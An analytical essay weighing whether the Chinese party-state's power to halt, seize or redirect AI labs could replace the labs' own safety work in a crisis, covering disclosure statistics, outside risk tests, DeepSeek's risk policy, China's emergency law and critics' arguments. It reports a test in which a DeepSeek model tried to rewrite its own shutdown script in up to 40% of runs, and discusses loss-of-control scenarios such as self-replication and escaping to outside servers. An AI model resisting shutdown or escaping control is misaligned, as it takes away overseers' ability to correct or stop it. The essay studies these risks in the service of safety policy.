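# Whether Chinese State Control Could Substitute for Company Safety Work in an AI Crisis

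## What is being compared: state power over AI labs and the labs' own safety work

China has the largest group of advanced AI developers outside the United States. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* estimates that their best models trail the top American ones by a year at most. Many of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run the trained parameters, and the developer cannot undo a release. Chinese developers publish little about catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a mass-casualty attack or an AI system that people can no longer control. But the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs) can block their releases, hold their staff and undo their deals.

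Some observers conclude that in a crisis, the Chinese state's power to halt, seize or redirect AI labs can make up for the labs' small safety teams and do the job of company safety work. This is the substitution claim. Company safety work means what a developer itself does to find and reduce catastrophic risk. These observers reason that a lab's own caution matters less if someone outside the lab can order it to stop at any moment, as the Chinese state can. Critics reply that the same state would speed up development, fail to see the danger, or see it and choose not to stop.

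State power would substitute for company safety work only if it removed about as much catastrophic risk as that work would have removed. The power to punish afterwards doesn't meet that test, since imprisoning an executive does nothing for the victims of an engineered pandemic. Fear of punishment might make developers more careful beforehand, but the reduction in risk would then come from the developers' own safety work, which the state would have caused rather than replaced.

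For a state order to avert a catastrophe, officials have to learn of the danger in time and decide to act, the order has to take effect, and stopping has to still help. If each of these four steps is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones succeeded, all four succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The 80% is invented, and only illustrates how quickly the odds fall when several steps must all succeed. The company safety work that state power would have to match is also imperfect. The researcher who put the American lead at a year or less describes the steps that American companies take as "commendable but insufficient".

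### The companies and the ministries

Nine developers make up most of the Chinese field. Four are large internet companies: Alibaba (the Qwen models), ByteDance (TikTok), Tencent (the messaging service WeChat) and Baidu (best known for its search engine). The other five are younger and work almost entirely on AI: DeepSeek, Moonshot (the Kimi models), Z.ai (the GLM models), MiniMax and StepFun. The strongest of the nine are frontier developers, meaning they build models at or near the highest level of capability.

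On the government side, five bodies have most of the say:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and public AI services, and runs the release gate, the security assessment and filing that a public AI service must pass before launch.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees telecoms, electronics and software, and in July 2026 was at work on a safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, as Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.
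- The Ministry of Commerce handles foreign trade and investment, including controls on which technology may leave the country.
- The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, steers investment and approves large projects.
- The Ministry of State Security does intelligence and counter-intelligence work, and can investigate and detain people on national-security grounds.

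### Three kinds of crisis

"AI crisis" covers situations with rather little in common, and state power could be strong in one and useless in another.

In a misuse crisis, the model works as its users intend, and they use it to mount a large cyberattack or build a biological weapon. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, from July 2026, discusses such a case. The White House had been alarmed by the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and in June a co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would have an equally capable model before the end of the year.

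Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. How easily they can stop it depends largely on where the model runs. If customers use it through the developer's servers, the developer can in principle switch it off. If the developer has released the weights, there are copies on machines that neither the developer nor any ministry has a list of.

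A model can also be dangerous while it is still inside a lab. Thieves might copy it, it might act against its developer during testing, or the developer might use it to build its successor, with capabilities growing faster than anyone can check them. Nobody outside the company has used such a model, so the company's own staff are the first people who could notice trouble.

### What company safety work consists of

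The best guide to the contents of company safety work is the frontier safety policy, a developer's written commitment to test for dangerous capabilities and to apply set precautions when thresholds are crossed. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the early policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Put together with the ordinary engineering that such policies presuppose, the work comes to roughly this:

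- Dangerous-capability tests. Staff try to get the model to do its worst, for instance to plan a cyberattack. They have to push hard enough to bring out its full ability, because a half-hearted test reveals only what the model does when asked once. The policies that METR compared typically provide for tests during training, before deployment and again afterwards.
- Thresholds, fixed in advance, at which a capability triggers tighter precautions.
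- Alignment training, which is meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and accept correction.
- Guardrails and monitoring on the company's servers, which filter requests and answers and flag suspicious use.
- Security against theft of the model's parameters.
- Release and halt rules: the conditions under which the company will hold back a model, or stop developing it, because its precautions fall short.
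- Some form of accountability, such as a board or an outside party that checks whether the company keeps to its policy.

A government order could most obviously substitute for the labs' halt rules. Most of their other safety tasks either produce the knowledge that a decision to halt would be based on or make the model less dangerous to begin with.

The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that many governments support, counted at least 12 companies with such policies in its second key update (2025), more than double the number at the start of that year. METR also listed 12 policies in 2025, none from a Chinese company.

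### How much Chinese developers publish

The broadest count comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. Its researchers checked 857 models that the nine developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, looking for a published safety-evaluation result that they could match to each specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, reports that 31 releases (3.6%) had such a result, and only nine (1.1%) had it at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases, which leaves 13 with some disclosure but no result tied to the model.

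The percentages probably overstate the neglect, because a count by release gives a small model from 2021, which didn't need a bioweapons evaluation, the same weight as a 2026 flagship. But the number of timely results is low even allowing for this. If all nine were for flagship models, they would still average only one per company in nearly six years. The other 22 of the 31 results appeared only after launch, which limits their use for an open-weight model.

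Chinese developers had promised more than this. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, part of the state research institute CAICT, released safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The text closely follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from around the world made at a summit in Seoul, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Companies restated the Chinese commitments in summer 2025 through the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions that, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), calls itself China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The new text put slightly more weight on preventing frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part. AI Frontiers reports that compliance with the Seoul pledges is patchy worldwide and that none of the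 Chinese signatories had fulfilled theirs.

All of this concerns what companies publish, and China Economic Review notes that they could have run tests privately. Some testing must exist that the public never sees, because the release gate requires a security assessment. DeepSeek also had an internal AI ethics committee that it never mentioned until it published a risk policy in December 2026.

*Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* is harsher, saying that Chinese companies neither test for dangerous capabilities before deployment nor follow published safety policies. That may well have been true of most of them. But its first example is that DeepSeek had no *documented* safety testing, which could also be the case if DeepSeek had tested privately. The difference matters for the claim that state control could substitute for company safety work, because officials can demand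 the results of a private test only if someone ran it.

Research papers are also a weak guide to companies' own safety work. Chinese researchers published about two AI safety papers a month in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by the middle of 2026, according to a database that Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* cites. The podcast's host guesses that English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. China clearly has people who know how to do the work, but the count covers the whole country, and a paper on how to test models doesn't show that a company tested the model it released.

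### What outside tests have found

Outside testers can get around the problem of unpublished work by examining the model itself. The main source of such tests is Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including American ones, in four areas: cyber offense, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. Concordia summarises the results for each area in a Risk Index.

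The first round ran to the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that, over the preceding year, the cumulative maximum of the index (the highest value that any model had reached) rose by 31% in cyber offense, 38% in biological risk, 17% in chemical risk and 50% in loss of control. Because this maximum reflects only the worst model, it can rise even if most developers' models improve. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models kept a low index in all four areas. The index for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose sharply early on and then fell, at least in cyber offense. Unpublished safety work at these three companies may explain that fall, although the index alone cannot confirm it.

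Concordia's 2026 results are less encouraging. In May, its newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia moved to a second version of the platform in July, so the August jump may not be comparable with the 2025 percentages. Both findings cover the whole set of developers, not just the Chinese ones.

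Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published that November, gives a more direct look at a Chinese company by testing a single model. DeepSeek commissioned the study, but Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. In one test, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them.

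These rates hold for one artificial scenario and don't predict how often the model would resist a shutdown in ordinary use. The gap between them matters because DeepSeek's guardrails run on its own servers. People who download the weights get the model without those guardrails, so 40% is the relevant figure for an open-weight release. If "0813" means August 13, since DeepSeek's version labels are usually dates, the assessment came out more than three months after the model did.

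### Signs that the gap is narrowing

From September 2026 on, Chinese developers announced safety measures more often than ever before. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in September, followed in October by a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the ability of Moonshot's Kimi to carry out cyberattacks. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that Alibaba and Tencent then said they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to make open-weight releases safer.

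Weakening the model itself makes sense for a company that releases its weights, because it is one of the few precautions that still work after users download the model. Users can train the model further, though, and may restore some of what the company removed. The measures at Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot also address only cyberattacks, which fits Concordia's finding in May of progress on misuse but little on loss of control.

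DeepSeek went furthest on paper. On December 3, 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk, and the document has most of the parts of a frontier safety policy. The fullest account is by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The policy covers four risk areas:

- cyberattacks on a large scale;
- chemical and biological risks, where the worry is that a model lowers the barrier to making or using a weapon;
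- harmful manipulation, of large populations or of people who take weighty decisions;
- loss of control.

In each area, DeepSeek's assessors ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available precautions reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, gives the example of deception, distinguishing a model that can deceive from one that is also inclined to.

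The assessors then compare the model with its competitors and place it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's level in a given risk area | What DeepSeek requires before public download |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | The routine safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict precautions (preferably ones that survive release), tests without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and explicit approval from the ethics committee |
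| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, which DeepSeek documents internally; otherwise no public download |

A red-line analysis assesses how close a model comes to an unacceptable outcome. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote together. A model that DeepSeek approves for online service needs separate approval for public download. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each release, a short document that summarises the test results and the reasons for the decision. If all companies kept such a promise, a future count like SemiAnalysis's would look very different.

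One weakness in the design is that the tiers are relative. If a rival releases an open-weight model that is of real help to someone planning a cyberattack, every DeepSeek model that is slightly worse at cyberattacks then falls into L1 and needs only the routine assessment. This is defensible because a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is free to download. But if several developers reason the same way, each L2 release raises the level at which the next company's model counts as routine, without anyone deciding that it should. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem, because its assessors must record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one. It is unclear how much weight the cumulative figure carries in a decision.

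The tiers also govern release, but a dangerous model can do harm inside the lab without being released. DeepSeek does commit to assessing models during training and protecting their parameters from theft. American developers have recently gone further. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model from November to January. Both 观察者网 and 刘 describe these pauses alongside DeepSeek's policy, and neither reports a pause at a Chinese company.

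It is unclear who would enforce DeepSeek's commitments. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee may invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The safety margin for an L3 model goes into an internal record. 刘 doubts that companies will follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

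On December 4, one day after publication, 观察者网 found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and relied on copies users had saved. The outlet gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be revising the text, and its staff may be applying the tiers anyway, though the policy would no longer be public.

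## The case that Beijing's power to intervene can do the work of company safety teams

The view that state power can make up for thin safety teams tends to appear in a few sentences of online discussion, usually as a contrast. An American lab may do whatever no one has yet banned, while a Chinese lab knows that officials may close the company or jail its managers. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

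1. The party-state can stop any lab in China quickly, without first winning a court case.
2. Its leaders fear disorder and loss of control for their own reasons, so nobody has to pressure them into caring.
3. The state does not depend on the profits of any one lab.
4. A commercial board sometimes lets a dangerous project run because stopping would cost the company too much.

So the party-state would stop some dangerous projects that a commercial board would let run. This conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises alone, because officials would also need to know which projects are dangerous.

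A simple calculation illustrates premises 3 and 4. Suppose a project would earn a company a profit π, but with probability p it causes a disaster that wipes out the company, which is worth V. A board that cares only about the company's money stops the project when the expected loss pV exceeds π, so when p > π/V. The state weighs the project's benefit to the country, B, against the harm a disaster would do to the whole country, H, which is much larger than V. It stops the project when p > B/H. If the company is worth $100 billion and the project would earn it $10 billion, the board stops the project only when the chance of disaster is above 10%. If the harm to the country would be $10 trillion and the benefit $100 billion, the state stops it when the chance is above 1%.

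The figures are invented, but the comparison supports the argument's point that companies bear only a small part of the harm they might cause. The argument could fail, however, if officials believe that the project could decide the rivalry with the United States and is therefore worth $2 trillion to China. Their threshold would then rise to 20%, making the board more cautious than they are. The state may not need one lab's profits, but that doesn't make it more cautious if it wants something bigger from the same lab. Premise 4 is also only sometimes true, since OpenAI has paused internal training to meet its own safety standards, as 观察者网 and 刘 reported.

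Central control might also help by reducing the race between domestic labs. If one of China's nine main developers pauses alone, it loses customers and staff to the other eight. A single authority could order all nine to slow down at once, so none would fall behind a domestic rival. This effect is probably weak, and some of the people who raise it agree. The race against American labs would continue, and the argument is strongest if the state has already put the leading projects under its direct control, which creates other problems.

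### Whether the leaders fear losing control

There is decent evidence for premise 2, at least in what senior leaders say. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the Davos forum in early 2025 that unchecked global competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely but neglected threat. *AI Safety in China #19*, from Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that Ding compared AI development to driving on a highway, where nobody can safely accelerate without working brakes. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments delay regulation, according to the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026).

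Xi Jinping followed in July, saying at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects such encouraging statements, adds that he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. Officials deciding what to work on will probably pay more attention to a speech by Xi than to most regulations, even though it is not law.

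These statements show that the leaders know of the danger and are willing to discuss it publicly, but not how they would weigh it against growth or the rivalry with the United States. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026) said that AI safety had risen much higher on Beijing's agenda but that the leadership hadn't made up its mind about it.

Fear of AI may also push China's leaders towards faster development. In September 2026 State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. If he worries mainly about American models, he has a reason to want Chinese ones to catch up.

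### The release gate

The first premise is largely a matter of law, and the most developed piece of law is the release gate. It comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023 and are binding. Article 17 applies to any public service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which presumably takes in every popular chatbot. The process goes roughly like this:

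1. The provider assesses its own service against official safety requirements.
2. It files its algorithm with the CAC and submits the assessment report.
3. Regulators review the filing. They can also inspect the provider, and they already collect information on its training data, algorithms and safety controls.
4. The provider launches the service once it has cleared the gate.

Officials can keep a service off the market by withholding clearance, without having to sue anyone. The process is now routine. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the measures took effect, and by April 2025 providers had filed 346 services, or about 17 a month. These figures come from Hogue-Spears's *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, which makes the best case that the clearance process would be useful in a future crisis.

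The current filing process mainly tests for the wrong thing. The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document that supports the measures, tells providers to concentrate on illegal and unhealthy information, which it defines mainly by a list of 29 risks. A model could pass such a test and still greatly help someone plan a cyberattack. Hogue-Spears thinks this would be easy to fix. Regulators could require developers to disclose advanced cyber and autonomous capabilities, file again after retraining a model or connecting it to new tools, and accept limits on who gets access. These requirements would fit into the existing filing and would need new technical standards but no new legal theory.

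The scope of the gate is harder to fix. The measures regulate services offered to the Chinese public but not research or internal tools, so a model that is dangerous while still in the lab never reaches the gate. It is also unclear how far they cover a developer that only uploads a model's weights for others to run. Hogue-Spears calls open-weight release the hardest decision for Beijing, partly because Chinese AI has spread most successfully abroad through free downloads.

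Even with these extensions, the gate would only control who receives a finished model. Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to let agencies and trusted institutions test a Mythos-class model first and to give the public a reduced version later. Hogue-Spears also sees "little evidence of a halt" to development. If that is right, an extended gate would help a fair amount against misuse by the public but very little against a model that escapes its developer's control.

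### Emergency powers

For a crisis inside a lab, the most relevant statute is the National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024), in force since November 2024. It covers four kinds of emergency: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents. AI isn't listed, but the law's definition of an emergency includes sudden events that cause or may cause serious social harm, so most AI crises would fall into one of these categories. A cyberattack that blacks out a city could count as an accident or a public security incident. An engineered pandemic would be a public health incident, for which the law on infectious diseases takes priority.

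Suppose that an AI system in a Chinese data centre starts to attack the power grid. Under the final text, which Wei (2024) prints alongside the two earlier drafts, the response would go something like this:

1. The company tries to contain the danger and reports it to the county government (Article 78).
2. The county government takes the first measures and reports upwards, skipping a level if necessary (Article 17).
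3. If the emergency is "especially serious", the State Council, China's cabinet, decides on the response under the premier's leadership. It can set up a national command, whose orders have the same legal force as the State Council's own (Articles 19 and 20).
4. The command can forbid the use of equipment, suspend business activities that might spread the harm, and require people with special expertise to help (Article 73). If it treats the attack as a public security incident, it can take control of equipment and of the electricity supply in a given area (Article 74). It can also requisition property, in return for compensation (Article 12), and demand information from companies (Article 83).
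5. The command sends its orders to the standing committee of the people's congress at the same level, for the record (Article 25).

No step in this sequence requires a judge's approval. Article 10 tells officials to keep their measures proportionate and to prefer those that intrude least on people's rights, but a company that disagreed would in practice have to obey first and complain later. So premise 1 looks legally right once an AI system is doing visible harm. The government could cut the power, take the servers and put the lab's own engineers to work on the problem.

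The law is vaguer about a system that hasn't done any harm yet. Articles 73 and 74 apply after an incident has occurred. Article 67 covers the period before one, when officials have issued a high-level warning, and lists measures such as putting rescue teams on standby, guarding important infrastructure, evacuating people and closing places at risk. None of these plainly covers an order to stop a training run because the resulting model might be dangerous. Article 62 does give officials a general duty to take preventive measures when they expect a major emergency, and Article 67 ends with a catch-all for protective measures that other rules provide for. Officials could probably use one of these provisions to justify such an order, and few companies would argue. But the drafters clearly had floods, explosions and epidemics in mind, and Article 56 mentions AI as a technology that should help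 emergency responders.

AI services became a separate subject of emergency planning in September 2025, when TC260, the standards committee that writes many of China's technical AI standards, issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). It ranks their severity by factors such as the importance of the service and the size of the business losses. Concordia AI notes in *AI Safety in China #23* that the guide creates procedures and institutional foundations but refers only briefly to frontier risks. A company that followed it would know how to respond to a data leak but would have much less guidance if a model copied itself to outside servers.

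### Official guidance on loss of control

Official documents, mostly guidance, do discuss that kind of scenario. TC260 released its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, under the direction of the CAC. The framework says it cannot be ruled out that a future AI will acquire resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, released a year later, adds that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might come first. It also adopts a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website says the principle concerns risks to human survival.

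According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), version 2.0 suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations", meaning mechanisms that let people shut a system down at once, and also calls for humans to keep the final decision at critical stages. A circuit breaker is close to the kind of state intervention the substitution claim relies on, but it has to be built into the system beforehand, and the people best placed to build it work for the developer.

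Framework 2.0 isn't binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become so fairly fast. The first version led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months, and some of these standards were in effect a year after that version came out. But the standards they mention concern labels on AI-generated content, which is closer to Beijing's long-standing interest in controlling information. The framework's grading system is a second step towards firmer rules. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five levels, from low to extremely serious risk, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading system into a formal standard.

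Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework is mainly for domestic use rather than foreign audiences, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event and not at the United Nations a week later. This supports premise 2. They also judged that China still gave development more weight than risk, in both words and practice.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also contains evidence for both sides. Its preface says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The section on principles opens by calling innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and the prevention of safety risks the starting point and goal.

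In May 2026 the CAC and other authorities issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final say over an agent's decisions with the user. The Straits Times calls these provisions requirements but mentions no penalties, so their legal force is unclear.

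The legal position by late 2026 was roughly this:

| Instrument | Date | What it contributes in a crisis | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, Article 17 | August 2023 | A veto over the launch of public AI services | Yes |
| Emergency Response Law | In force November 2024 | Power to halt activities, control electricity, requisition property and demand information | Yes |
| Emergency guide for generative AI | September 2025 | Categories and severity grades for incidents | No |
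| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | 2025 | A legal basis for later AI rules | Yes, but without specific duties |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | A loss-of-control scenario, and the advice to build shutdown mechanisms | No |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Detection and blocking of improper agent behaviour | Unclear |
| Xi Jinping's call for human control | July 2026 | A political signal to officials | No |
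| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | A warning about self-improving AI, and more on agents | Presumably not |

A comprehensive AI law might change this. The legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. For now, officials get their strongest powers from rules about public chatbots and about disasters, while the documents that deal with loss of control have little or no legal force.

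Defenders of the substitution claim can reasonably answer that the missing rules matter less in China than they would elsewhere. Officials there often act through informal instructions, and in April 2026 the state planner undid Meta's completed purchase of the AI startup Manus without any AI-specific law. The lack of rules probably wouldn't prevent an order to stop, but it does affect preparation, because no binding rule clearly obliges a lab to build an off switch for its most capable internal model or to practise using it.

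### What Washington did in June 2026

When people made the substitution argument in 2025, they could take for granted that the American government was unlikely to interfere with an AI company in any meaningful way. That assumption lasted until the following June. Hogue-Spears gives the sequence:

- On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme under which developers could give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to a model before release.
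- On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.
- On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export-control authority to bar all foreign nationals from both models, inside and outside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models worldwide.
- On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. The broad release followed on July 9.

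The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Mythos came back first, for approved American organisations, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

The US government, which has no licensing system for AI, used an administrative order to take two of the world's most advanced models off the market three days after their launch, without first going to court. Fast intervention is clearly not unique to China. Beijing's power could still substitute for company safety work even if Washington has the same power. But the US case removes much of the reason for thinking that Chinese labs can safely do less of that work. American labs now operate under a government that can stop a release within days, and they also have larger safety programmes.

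Beijing still has some advantages over Washington. Its release gate works before launch, whereas the Commerce Department acted after the models had been available for three days, which would have been too late for an open-weight release. The gate is also a standing procedure that companies can plan for, while Washington assembled its tools within a month and still describes most of them as voluntary. The American order governed who could use a finished model, but didn't stop Anthropic from training the next one or running Mythos internally. China's emergency law also extends to a company's machines, electricity and engineers, although it clearly applies to them only after something has gone wrong.

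Beijing's advantage is therefore largest when a dangerous system is inside a lab, where the release gate doesn't apply and the American order would not have helped either. Beijing could do more there than Washington did in June, but only if someone at the lab had noticed the danger and reported it to the government.

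## The case that state control makes a catastrophe more likely

Beijing may be better placed than Washington to act on a report of trouble inside a lab, but critics think state control makes trouble more likely. If they are right, the state has to offset the risk it adds before it can replace any of the work of company safety teams. Suppose a lab left alone has a 5% chance of a crisis that would end in catastrophe unless the government stopped it, and state pressure raises this to 10%. A government that stops 41% of such crises, as in the earlier four-step example, still leaves a 5.9% chance of catastrophe. It would have to stop half of them just to get back to 5%. These percentages are only illustrative, and the dispute is over whether state pressure raises the risk, and how.

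### Drexel and Kelley on accidents in China

Drexel and Kelley (2023), in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, argued that the danger of AI accidents is more severe in China than anywhere else. Both worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They compare the danger to Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor and operator errors caused the accident and an authoritarian government's handling made it worse. Four features of the Chinese system could, they think, produce something similar with AI:

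- Pressure for fast progress. China wants to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Drexel and Kelley argue that a challenger often takes bigger risks than the country it wants to overtake. They also recall earlier campaigns for speed, such as the Great Leap Forward, during which an estimated 30 million people starved.
- Tolerance of hazards. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans.
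- Poor crisis management. Officials endanger their careers by passing bad news upwards, so they hide it. In the 1990s, local officials spent years suppressing reports that people were catching HIV through blood sales and transfusions. At least a million people caught the virus, and many of the officials won promotion. Drexel and Kelley see the same pattern in the SARS outbreak of 2002 and the first weeks of COVID-19.
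- Censorship of accidents. The public cannot demand reforms after a disaster that it never hears about, a condition that Drexel and Kelley call "disaster amnesia".

The four features reinforce each other. Censorship keeps accidents out of public memory, so people stay optimistic about new technology. Leaders who want faster progress then meet little resistance, and businesses that cut corners rarely face consequences. When something goes wrong, officials hide it and nobody learns enough to prevent the next accident. A careful lab wouldn't fully escape these problems, because it would face the same deadlines and hear little about other labs' mistakes.

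One of Drexel and Kelley's examples bears directly on whether state control could substitute for company safety work. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly edited the genes of human embryos, leading to the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies. They write that he at first received high praise in China, and that the government turned against him only after an international outcry. He went to prison, but nobody could undo the experiment.

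CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which Drexel wrote with Caleb Withers, makes the argument more generally. It lists deficient safety cultures, competitive pressure and underinvestment in safety research among the conditions of AI development that shape catastrophic risk. The report argues that China is especially prone to deficient safety cultures because funding there rewards risky approaches to new technology, and AI leaders have long taken pride in their government's willingness to take risks. It also notes some early signs of concern about safety, but concludes that AI catastrophes have an "outsized likelihood" of starting in China.

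Part of that conclusion comes from CNAS's definition of a catastrophe as an event that calls for the highest level of state response and whose effects are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged". Under this definition, a government that handles crises badly will have more catastrophes, so the conclusion could be true even if Chinese labs have no more accidents than anyone else's. The conclusion still matters for the substitution claim, which relies on the state's ability to respond.

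The report also argues that countries which believe they are slightly behind take the greatest risks to catch up. This is in some tension with Drexel's support, in Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, for limiting China's access to advanced chips so that the most dangerous capabilities stay out of reach. Such limits probably do delay those capabilities, but they may also keep China believing that it is slightly behind, which by the report's reasoning is when countries are most reckless.

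Most of the evidence for the four features comes from outside AI. Drexel and Kelley list famines, epidemics, a train crash and a rocket accident, but they don't ask how many disasters to expect in a country of China's size that industrialised so quickly. They also don't count the accidents the state prevented, which would be hard to do. They acknowledge that China's AI drive had not yet produced a crisis, and that the United States also faces a high risk of damaging failures because it leads in new capabilities.

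Their claim about tolerance of hazards is also out of date. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described a "significant shift" over two years in how Chinese AI circles discussed safety. Kelley had asked in the interview whether Beijing's support for international standards was "all for show". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives fairly good evidence that scientists' concern, at least, is sincere. Most of the warnings it collects are in Chinese, and many come from speeches to purely Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to impress foreigners. It is less clear whether companies are sincere. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions against letting the hope for common ground obscure how differently China views AI and its strategic importance.

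The other three features have held up better. The pressure for speed has, if anything, grown. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) notes that the latest Five-Year Plan puts AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion. Censorship and officials' fear of reporting bad news are part of the political system as a whole, and a better AI safety framework would not remove either.

### How security pressure changes a lab

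Drexel and Kelley describe a whole country. A narrower mechanism could operate within a single lab, and it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to Chinese culture. Under securitized development, a state treats AI mainly as a matter of national security, with the secrecy and urgency that follow. Imagine that a lab builds a model with strong cyberattack abilities and the security services take an interest:

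1. The work becomes secret. The lab stops publishing papers, test results and model weights.
2. Outside researchers lose access. Nobody outside the project could run and publish a test like Concordia AI's of DeepSeek's V4 Pro.
3. Deadlines follow the rival's progress. When an American company announces a stronger model, the Chinese team has to match it, whether or not it has finished its own tests.
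4. Objections start to look like disloyalty. An engineer who asks for two more months of testing is also asking to give the rival two months, and can't take the concern to the public without revealing state secrets.

Some indirect evidence supports the third step. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how leaders judged China's technological and economic position. Leaders who think they are behind would therefore tend to loosen the rules. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that many Chinese military tenders set short development times. But these tenders are for quick and fairly cheap trials, so they are weak evidence of how the army would manage the training of a frontier model.

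The United States provides a partial example of the fourth step. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, discusses a dispute earlier that year in which Anthropic wanted to bar the Pentagon from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly resisted. The essay predicts that the state's position in such disputes will harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable. Anthropic could at least argue its case openly. Remler thinks no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the party, although practical obstacles slow the military's adoption of civilian technology.

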